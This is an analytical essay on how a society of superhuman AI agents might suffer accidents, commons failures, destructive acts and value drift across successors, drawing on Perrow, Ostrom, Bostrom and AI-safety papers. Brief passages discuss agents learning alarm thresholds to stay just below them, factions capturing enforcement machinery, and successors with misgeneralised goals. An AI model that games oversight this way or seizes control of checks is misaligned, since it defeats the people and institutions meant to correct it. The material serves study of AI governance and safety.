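Even a society with excellent, independent safeguards might have accidents because of how its parts interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Tight coupling means that each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack for recovery.

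His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They thought the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each of these faults was fairly ordinary, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

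Perrow thought that extra safeguards could make matters worse because they add parts that can interact. The political scientist Scott Sagan gives an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and the crews of nuclear-armed fighters ran to their planes before an officer stopped them on the runway.

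Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, gave people overlapping duties and encouraged them to report their own mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing.

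Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and that no organisation can do both. But the Berkeley group found that aircraft carrier crews switched between the two, following the chain of command in routine work and deferring to whoever knew most when something went wrong.

Both theories are hard to test. If a complex system has never had a disaster, Perrow's supporters can say that it will have one eventually. The Berkeley group chose to study organisations that had already succeeded, and it is hard to know how much of that success was luck. Sagan concluded from near misses with American nuclear weapons that Perrow was closer to the truth, but none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war.

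Superhuman agents could probably follow the Berkeley group's advice better than any navy, because they could rehearse emergencies constantly and shift authority instantly. They might also understand systems that would baffle human operators, since how complex a system seems depends partly on who is trying to understand it. A society of such agents could find the Three Mile Island nuclear plant simple. But it would presumably build much more complicated systems, and the most complicated components would be the agents themselves, whose behaviour none of them could fully predict.

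Frequent contact between agents can also weaken their checks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One of the failures they describe is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. If our five checkers can read earlier verdicts before starting, the society may get five signatures but only one independent inspection. An easy precaution is to keep the verdicts secret until all five are in.

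### Fourteen seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report published that September by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traces the worst of the fall to a large investor that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. The investor's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

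High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. As prices fell, other traders withdrew, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent.

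An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Investigators still disagree about the causes. The exchange disputed the regulators' account of the large sale. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, including on the day of the crash, with orders he intended to cancel.

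Whatever started the crash, trading programs that broadly followed their instructions drove prices down faster than a human supervisor could understand what was happening. Superhuman supervisors would react faster, but that would help little if the programs they supervised were faster too.

The five-second pause is encouraging for the optimists, because it caused little disruption and someone had planned it in advance. Superhuman agents could build similar pauses into many of their systems. But some systems can't pause. An electricity grid, for example, has to match supply to demand from one second to the next.

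### How close to their limits the agents would work

People often use safer equipment to do more dangerous things. Radar, for example, lets ships' captains go faster in fog. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. If superhuman agents responded to better safeguards as Peltzman described, they would build faster and more ambitious systems until accidents were as common as before.

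A simple model shows how this could be rational. Suppose that a factory earns *s* a year if it runs at speed *s*. Its yearly chance of a serious accident is (*s*/*c*)², where *c* measures the capability of the agents running it, and an accident costs ten years' earnings. The expected yearly profit is

*s* − 10*s*(*s*/*c*)².

Profit is highest when (*s*/*c*)² equals 1/30. Agents that are twice as capable therefore run the factory twice as fast and earn twice as much, but they still have a serious accident about once every thirty years.

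The same model shows why the risk need not stay constant. If an accident costs a thousand years' earnings, the best choice is a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000. Agents that expect to exist for millions of years have a lot to lose, so they might well choose wide safety margins. Humans have sometimes done this too. Commercial flying has grown greatly since the 1970s, yet the risk of dying on a flight has fallen more than tenfold.

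Wide margins depend on the agents knowing where their limits are. If every agent inherits the same mistaken belief that *c* is twice its true value, they will all run their factories twice as fast as they should, and the risk will be four times what they intended. Competition could also push them to cut their margins.

Agents worried about shared mistakes could keep a variety of designs, trained on different data and built in different ways, and some evidence suggests this would help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. They then examined the models' mistakes on ten other sets of tests. Shared failures, corrected for chance, were about half as common among the most dissimilar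 pairs of models as among the most similar, though still more common than chance would predict.

A society that chose its checkers for their measured diversity, however, might simply get worse ones. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found that several common measures of diversity largely reflect how accurate the models are. In the main test, a vote among three models beat the best of the three only about 10 per cent of the time.

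The society also has to recognise which dissenter is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 per cent of legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. This is less of a problem for a reactor, because the agents can investigate an objection instead of outvoting it, and one well-founded objection could be enough to stop construction.

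Diversity offers less protection when all the agents are working towards the wrong target. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that mixing models restores independence only for faults that the specification covers. If the specification for a sea wall underestimates the highest possible wave, five different agents may all confirm that the wall meets it. The agents could also write separate specifications, but that would add to the burden of diversity, and an agent that gives up the best available design for the sake of variety bears this burden alone while the whole society benefits.

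## Shared resources, destructive technology and the need for enforcement

A society of careful agents can ruin a resource they all need when each agent keeps the whole gain from an act and the damage falls on everyone. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, using the example of herders who each add one more animal to a shared pasture.

### Ten agents and one lake

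Ten agents cool their data centres with water from the same lake. Taking an extra load of water earns an agent 1 and does damage worth 3, which falls equally on all ten. The agent's own share of the damage is 0.3, so it gains 0.7 overall, whatever the others do.

| How many of the other nine take extra water | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from taking it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 |
| Five | −1.5 | −0.8 |
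| All nine | −2.7 | −2 |

So all ten take the water, and each ends up with −2, although each would have had 0 if all had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players instead of two.

A cleverer agent would make the same choice, because by holding back it would still give up 1 and avoid only 0.3 in damage. If better technology made both the gain and the damage ten times larger, each agent would be 7 better off taking the water, and after all ten took it, each would end up with −20. Copies that expected to choose alike might hold back, as in the two-player game.

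Greater ability can also create a commons problem. If the lake refills by 100 units a year, the agents can't drain it when each can pump only 8 units a year, but they can once each can pump 12.

A charge of more than 0.7 on each extra load makes restraint the better choice for an agent. Economists usually recommend a charge equal to the damage done to others, called a Pigouvian tax, which here is 2.7. Under that tax, an agent takes an extra load only if the load is worth more than 3 to that agent, which is also when the group gains overall. But if the agents catch only one offender in ten, the penalty has to exceed 7 to deter overuse.

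Someone also has to catch offenders, and this can be a second commons problem. Suppose preventing one offence leaves the inspector 0.5 worse off but spares it only 0.3 in damage. No agent will volunteer, even though the offence would do 2.7 of damage in total to the nine agents other than the offender.

Four of the ten agents could benefit from holding back even if the other six don't. If they make a binding pact to hold back as long as all four do, each gets −1.8 instead of −2, and none of them wants to leave, because that would end the pact. But the six outsiders get −0.8 each, so every agent would rather be an outsider, and the pact may never form.

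### When the others adapt

The payoffs in the lake example stay fixed, whereas real neighbours change their behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes in an agent's surroundings that happen because others respond to its behaviour. An example is a neighbour raising its prices because the agent has started buying, whereas a drought is a change from outside.

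An agent that learns only from past records can fail to account for how its own purchases change prices. Suppose that, in the records, a neighbour sells spare electricity every night for 1 less per unit than it is worth. An agent relying on those records would expect to gain 20 by buying 20 units. But the neighbour raises its price by 0.05 for each unit the agent buys, so the actual gain from *x* units is *x*(1 − 0.05*x*). The agent gains 5 from buying 10 units, gains nothing from 20, and loses 15 on 30. Beyond 10 units, each further purchase looks profitable based on the records but makes the agent worse off.

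Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property. An agent's strategy has it when the change that most improves results on past data makes results worse in practice. They give four conditions that together lead to it if the others react strongly enough:

1. The others choose their best response to the agent's strategy.
2. Their response changes smoothly as the strategy changes.
3. The change in strategy would have paid off if the others had not responded.
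4. Their response hurts the agent.

The proof is only a sketch, but the reasoning is simple. The agent gains directly but loses from the others' reactions, and the loss is bigger than the gain if those reactions are strong enough. The proof does not show how often reactions are that strong, or that the society as a whole loses. In the electricity example, the neighbour profits from the higher price.

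Trivedi and colleagues make two further claims that rest on argument. The first is that more capable agents provoke stronger and more sudden reactions, because they exploit patterns more thoroughly and so give others more reason to change. The second is that such reactions can tip a whole society into a worse equilibrium. Smart electricity grids are a modest example. When many automated devices respond to the same low price, they may all switch on at once and then all switch off when the price jumps, which makes demand less stable.

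One objection is that a superhuman agent would foresee the neighbour's reaction and stop at 10 units. The self-undermining property is a danger mainly to what Trivedi and colleagues call a solipsistic superintelligence, which in the extreme case can predict everything except the response to its own arrival. To support their doubts about prediction, they note that decades of better modelling have not made financial markets predictable over long periods, because traders act on the predictions. This is only weak evidence that agents would misjudge one another more as they improved. Perfect foresight would not save the lake either, because every agent in that example already knows exactly what the others will do.

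### Acts by which one member can harm all

A shared lake is damaged only if many agents misuse it, but some technologies might let a single agent do as much harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since technologies can't be uninvented. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

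His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban the parts, but people would have some hidden away. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, there would be enough of them to destroy hundreds of cities. We now know that a bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

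Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have the usual wide range of human motives, so a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

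Bostrom counts commons problems as another way a world can be vulnerable. He imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small part of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the population does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would help only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

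Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too much on governance.

A society of superhuman agents with no authority above them would share the first two features of Bostrom's default condition, unless its members built something to replace that authority. It might not share the third. Bostrom sees little hope in changing people's motives, because that would require re-engineering human nature worldwide. Agents that can edit their own goals might manage such a change. But goals from many different training processes could vary more than human goals do.

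### A million reliable agents

Even extremely reliable agents can be dangerous in large numbers. Imagine a million of them, each with a yearly chance of one in a hundred million of committing an act that ruins the society. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − (1 − 10^−8)^1,000,000,

or about 1 per cent. Over a century it is about 63 per cent.

| Number of agents | Each agent's yearly chance | Society's risk in a year | Society's risk in a century |
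|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | Over 99.9% | Virtually certain |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 10% | Over 99.9% |

Agents that can copy themselves could quickly grow in number from a million to a billion, and each would then have to be a thousand times more reliable to keep the overall risk the same.

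The calculation assumes that one act is enough, that the chance stays the same for a century, and that the agents' failures are independent. Shared flaws work differently here than they did among the reactor inspectors. If the agents were so alike that each year either all or none of them would commit the act, the society's yearly risk would be the same as a single agent's, one in a hundred million. But copies end up in different situations, and only one has to meet the situation that triggers the flaw.

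The benefit of making the agents more reliable depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Halving each agent's chance of committing a ruinous act in the first row lowers the century's risk from 63 to 39 per cent. If the society could otherwise expect ten ruinous acts in a century, halving the chance would still leave a risk of over 99 per cent. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of destructive people would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because he is uncertain, by several orders of magnitude, how many of them a black-ball technology would require.

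### Ruin with good intentions

An agent could ruin the society without being hostile. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described such a case in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. Several agents share a goal, and each can take some step alone. Each judges for itself whether the step would do good. The step happens if even one of them thinks it would, so the most optimistic agent effectively makes the decision.

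For example, ten agents each consider whether to release a self-replicating machine that is meant to clean up orbital debris but would cause a disaster. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. With a hundred agents it is over 99 per cent. Better judgement reduces the risk, but adding more agents can cancel out the improvement. If each agent's chance of a wrong conclusion were only one in 10,000, the chance of a release would be about 0.1 per cent with ten agents, but a release would be almost certain with a million.

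Requiring at least six of the ten to agree would cut the risk from 40 per cent to about three in a million. Alternatively, each agent could suppose that it was the only one in favour, and hold back if that would mean it had probably made a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend measures of this kind. However, the risk falls by less if the agents share a blind spot, and an agent that disagrees with the majority is sometimes right.

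Voting ought to be easy for superhuman agents because they could confer quickly, but conferring can spread the danger. In Bostrom's story about the easy bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the secret and wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without revealing it. Similarly, an agent that consults nine others about a dangerous discovery may give each of them the ability to act on it alone.

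### Attack, defence and scale

Good enough defences might keep a destructive act from being ruinous. In the models Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe present in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), growing investment by both sides of a conflict favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a small army can't guard all of a long border, so an invader can find gaps. When both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

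They expect something similar in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so each flaw is usable with probability *q*(1 − *q*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it can use at least one |
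|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of them. After that, progress on both sides helps the defender. But where one flaw is enough to cause a disaster, the defender isn't reasonably safe until it finds nearly all of them. Superhuman agents might manage this, since they could search their own software exhaustively, and this is one of the better reasons to hope that some dangers shrink as agents become more capable.

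The software model doesn't apply to every weapon, because it assumes a limited stock of flaws that the defender can repair. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear explosions, for instance, and that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even when technology has gone as far as it can. He recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, which would itself require collective restraint in a society of competing agents.

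### Institutions for a commons

People who expect superhuman agents to manage their own risks can point out that humans have managed commons well for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems for her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. Where farmers take turns using an irrigation channel, the next farmer has a strong incentive to be there and make sure the previous one stops on time, so monitoring takes very little extra effort.

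Ostrom compared systems that had lasted with others that had collapsed, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more also contribute more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
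5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities allow the users to make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Superhuman agents would probably do well on several of these. They could meter every litre of water, settle disputes in seconds and revise their rules daily. Clear membership would be harder, because an agent can copy itself or reappear under a new name. Trivedi and colleagues think competition favours cooperative behaviour only if partners can recognise one another, reputations last, and cheats suffer before the damage builds up. They say AI systems often fail to meet these conditions, since a developer can retrain a system or run it through a front company. They also worry that a capable system will find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can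 close them, though regulators in this society would be superhuman too.

Ostrom's evidence comes from groups of roughly 50 to 15,000 people who depended on the resource and mostly expected to stay. Her graduated penalties suit the lake, where a first offence does little harm, but are no use against an agent whose first offence destroys everything.

### Markets, reputations and deposits

Current proposals for AI agents try to build similar institutions into markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "sandbox economies", linked digital markets where agents trade with one another and designers control how far problems can spread to the human economy. For example, designers might give agents their own currency and limit its exchange for ordinary money. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, adds taxes, deposits and insurance. Both papers'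 proposals are meant for agents that are supervised by humans and less capable than the ones in this society. Most of the mechanisms could work among superhuman agents, but somebody would still have to monitor the agents, punish violations and pay the costs.

| Institution | Who monitors? | Who punishes? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions of rights to use a resource | Whoever meters its use | The operator, by cutting off access | Buyers, and losers with urgent needs |
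| Reputation | Trading partners, who issue signed records | Partners who refuse to deal, or an authority that revokes records | Honest newcomers, who have no record yet |
| Taxes on damage to others | Whoever estimates the damage | The operator, by collecting the tax | The agent that does the damage, if the estimate is right |
| Deposits | An independent overseer | An automatic contract, which takes the deposit | All depositors, whose funds sit idle |
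| Insurance | Insurers | Insurers, by raising premiums or refusing cover | All policyholders |
| Layered oversight | AI overseers | Automated courts, then human experts | All members, through fees and delays |

An auction would suit the lake well. The agents would agree on how much water they can safely take, and each would receive the same budget to bid with. Agents that badly need water could spend more of their budget on it. In the ideal case, no agent would prefer another's purchases and leftover money to its own, a standard of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. More capable bidders would still tend to do better, and somebody would have to stop agents from pumping water they haven't bought.

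Tomašev and colleagues illustrate a commons tax with a database that many agents search. An agent that fills the database with repetitive material makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Under the tax, an agent would pay a lot to add information that is 95 per cent redundant and little to add something new and checkable. A program can measure repetition fairly easily. Pricing the risk from a new kind of reactor is much harder, and the agent that builds it will know more about the risk than whoever sets the tax.

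Reputation works through credentials. A marketplace might sign a record that a seller has completed a thousand sales honestly, and a future buyer can check the signature. The record is only as trustworthy as the marketplace that signed it. The system also fails if a banned agent can return under a new identity, or if one agent can pose as thousands. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes to prevent this by linking some accounts to a human being, for example through an iris scan. That wouldn't work in a society made up only of AI agents. They would need to tie identities to something else that is scarce, such as registered hardware, and someone would have to maintain the register.

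An agent can be required to hand over a deposit before it takes on a risky task, and lose it if it behaves badly. To deter the agent, the deposit must be large enough, which in the lake example means more than 7 if one offender in ten is caught. For an act that ruins the whole society, no deposit is large enough to cover the damage, and an agent that didn't mind dying wouldn't mind losing its deposit either. Bostrom similarly argues that no punishment can deter people who will accept any harm to themselves, even if the police are certain to catch them.

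If safety checks take time and computing power, agents that skip them can charge less and drive careful agents out of business. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. This works if customers themselves bear the harm that careless agents cause, but a customer who bears only a millionth of it has little reason to pay extra.

Agents might also learn exactly what sets off an alarm and stay just below that threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends that overseers keep some of their criteria secret, change them over time, and withhold details of the oversight system from the agents. This is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's finding that monitors should answer to the users, who can't easily judge a monitor if they don't know what it is looking for.

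Setting up such an economy is itself a collective action problem. As *Virtual Agent Economies* points out, no single actor controls how open a market is to the outside, because that depends on what all the participants do. An agent that trades freely with outsiders keeps the profit, but all participants share the risk. Superhuman agents could probably design better institutions than these, but they would still have to get one another to join.

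### Enforcement strong enough to stop everyone

The lake can survive some cheating. If one agent in ten takes extra water, each of the others loses only 0.3. A ruinous technology leaves far less room for cheating. In the society of a million agents, lowering the century's risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent requires stopping about 99 of every 100 attempts before they succeed.

Bostrom describes what enforcement might require among humans. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious activity, and officers would step in before anyone could finish a weapon. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Watching superhuman agents could take a much larger share of resources. If understanding what each agent was doing required another agent of equal ability, surveillance would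 use half of the society's computing power.

The larger worry is that the watchers could use their power for other purposes. An attempt might come from the society's most powerful member or from an alliance of many, so the enforcer would have to be able to inspect and overpower any member or alliance. Such an enforcer would be a singleton, or could soon make itself one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a similar tension in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their safeguards need some central machinery, and a powerful group that captured it could switch the safeguards off or use them as a weapon.

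Suppose that an enforcer stops 99 per cent of ruinous acts but has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling under the control of a faction that ruins the society. The risk of ruin over a century is then about 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without an enforcer, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the enforcer. If its yearly chance of capture were above 1 per cent, the society would be safer without it.

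One option is to limit what the enforcer controls. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine that could also make a deadly virus. Agents could similarly restrict the production of self-replicating machines to a few inspected factories and leave everything else alone. This works if the dangerous act needs something rare, as building a nuclear bomb does. It would not work if such a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery. The agents would also have to stop the enforcer from extending its own powers.

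They could instead divide the power to enforce. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for several independent overseers and for measures to keep any one group from gaining too much power or computing capacity. If five overseers each have a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and any three must agree to act, the chance that corrupt overseers can misuse the system is about 0.9 per cent. This assumes that each overseer's chance of corruption is independent of the others'. If all five run on the same flawed model, the chance of misuse could be as high as 10 per cent. Requiring four to agree would protect better against abuse, but two corrupt overseers could then block action against a real attack.

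A society could also enforce its rules without a central body by having its members punish one another. Each agent would refuse to trade with anyone who broke the rules, and with anyone who kept trading with the offender. Punishing is then in each agent's interest as long as it expects the rest to punish too, but if everyone expects nobody to punish, nobody will. Exclusion also works slowly and only after the offence, so it is better at protecting a shared lake than at protecting against a doomsday weapon. A majority could also use exclusion to starve out a minority it dislikes.

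The agents need less enforcement if no single act can ruin them all. They could spread out over many distant settlements, with separate energy supplies and no shared software, so that an attack on one leaves the others time to respond. If a ruinous act then took ten agents acting together instead of one, enforcers would have more evidence to find and could miss some lone offenders without disaster. Distance would make the settlements harder to attack, but also harder to inspect.

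Some combination of these measures might keep the risk low without giving any one agent control. The society might still count as a singleton if its members could together enforce rules on every agent in the world. Whether a faction could take over the society would then matter more to the members' safety than whether it was a singleton.

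## Successors, copying and the drift of values

Treaties, inspectors and courts can restrain the agents that exist when a society sets them up, but those agents will build, edit and copy others. An agent's successor is any agent that it builds, copies or turns itself into, and then hands power to. If successors don't share their makers' values, a society that avoids all conflict and accidents could still come to be controlled by agents its founders would have opposed. Human developers face the alignment problem, which is the task of giving an AI system the goals they intend. A society of superhuman agents would face the same problem whenever one of its members built another agent.

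### Why a successor might want something else

The law professor Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that giving a successor the intended goals is roughly as hard for an AI as for humans. An AI may be able to read its own objective function, the formula that scored it during training, and could train a successor with the same formula. But a system can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with high scores, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though it needed only half of them.

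Suppose developers score an AI on how many paperclips it makes, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same scoring formula. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is quicker and comes to value casting. It scores higher, but it uses metal that the first AI wanted to bend. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its real goals among its billions of parameters and transfer those instead of reusing the formula. Nobody could do that for the systems of 2024. Superhuman agents might manage it, particularly if they had been built to be easy to interpret.

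An exact copy needs no retraining, but it can still be a rival if its goal refers to itself, as with the copies told to make their own ports profitable. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

### Approving a design without foreseeing its actions

According to Vinge's principle, an agent can't vet a more capable successor by predicting everything it will do. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title term for reasoning about a mind, especially one like the reasoner's own, without being able to predict its exact outputs. The reasoner has to rely on more abstract knowledge, such as how the successor searches for plans and what it searches for. An agent does this on a small scale whenever it decides to think for another minute, because it doesn't know what it will conclude but trusts that its later thoughts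 will serve the same goals.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an AI general. Engineers can check that the drone's program obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war will invent strategies that nobody thought to check. Since a bad successor could be disastrous, an agent might want something close to a mathematical proof that a successor is safe before building it.

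Ideally, an agent would approve a successor it had designed, which would approve its own successor, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. Finding a design that can do this is called the tiling-agents problem. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why the obvious design fails. In that design, agent A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build agent B, which has the same rule and axioms.

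1. A can't list B's actions, so it has to prove in general that whatever B does will be safe.
2. B acts only on proofs. So A has to show, for every action, that if B can prove the action safe, then it is safe.
3. B's axioms are also A's. So A has to show that its own proofs of safety are always right.
4. By Löb's theorem, which allowed two FairBots to cooperate, a system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
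5. So if A could vouch for all its own proofs of safety, it could prove that every action is safe, including launching all its weapons. Its proofs would then be worthless.

This is the Löbian obstacle. A can still vouch for a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose there are ten levels of axioms, each strong enough to prove that the levels below it are sound. An agent at level ten can approve a successor at level nine, which can approve one at level eight, but an agent at level one can't approve any successor. Each generation could prove less than its maker, which is the opposite of what the agents want.

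The problem also affects agents that don't demand proof before they act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics that game theorists and philosophers use to model rational agents' knowledge and beliefs become inconsistent once the agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

There are also ways to stop the decline from level to level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. An agent restricted in this way hasn't really taken over from its maker, though. For an agent that edits itself, the restriction could mean limiting which parts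 of its code it may rewrite.

Trusting successors too easily causes a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually and doesn't mind who presses it. Each day it leaves the button alone because it expects its successor to press it. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

### Trust without proof

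Agents in the real world would mostly have to judge successors by probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, as long as it allows for a tiny margin of error. For example, a system that gives a statement a probability of 0.7 can be certain that this probability is between 0.699 and 0.701, but not that it is exactly 0.7. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach, probabilistic reflection, a partial way around the Löbian obstacle, and itself accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Soares and Fallenstein caution that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics.

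Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner that follows the method learns to trust its future beliefs. If it learns that it will later give some statement a probability of at least 0.9, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 0.9 or more now.

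This guarantee holds only in the long run, and the method needs far too much computation to be practical. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, and a successor could have excellent beliefs but the wrong goals. According to *Embedded Agency*, results on trusting successors had by 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers, which look for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

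Superhuman agents might still be able to build reliable successors. Human engineers build reliable machines without first proving that their own reasoning is sound, and agents could test a successor, watch it and switch it off if it misbehaved. But the Löbian obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, and if the agents can't be certain, every handover carries some risk, which could add up over many handovers.

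### How small errors add up

Suppose each generation of agents passes on its values intact with probability 0.999. The chance that the original values survive 1,000 generations is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. At one generation a day, 1,000 generations take less than three years.

A society could improve its chances by keeping three copies of each agent. After every generation the copies compare their values, and if one has changed, the other two overwrite it. The original values are then lost only if at least two copies change in the same generation. If the changes are independent, the probability of this is

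3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³,

or about three in a million. The chance of surviving 1,000 generations rises to about 0.997.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the values in one generation | Chance that they survive 1,000 generations | Chance that they survive a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | Practically none |
| Three independent copies | 3 in a million | 0.997 | 0.05 |
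| Five independent copies | 1 in 100 million | 0.99999 | 0.99 |
| Three copies, a tenth of changes shared by all | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | Practically none |
| Three copies, all changes shared | 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | Practically none |

As with the reactor inspectors, voting doesn't help against shared errors, which could arise here if all three copies read the same persuasive but mistaken argument. It also doesn't help if the original values were wrong, because it preserves bad values as well as good ones.

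### Keeping the same values for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They leave open how likely this is.

An institution that wanted to keep its values from drifting would have to store them without losing any information. Computers can already correct random errors in stored data, and copies in many places would survive local disasters. The institution could store whole minds instead of a short list of rules, and ask them about situations its founders had never imagined.

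It would also have to keep acting on those values, which is harder because learning can change what agents want. Even the meaning of their goals may shift. For example, a treaty might require agents to protect every member of the society, but members might later merge and split so freely that nobody can say what counts as a member.

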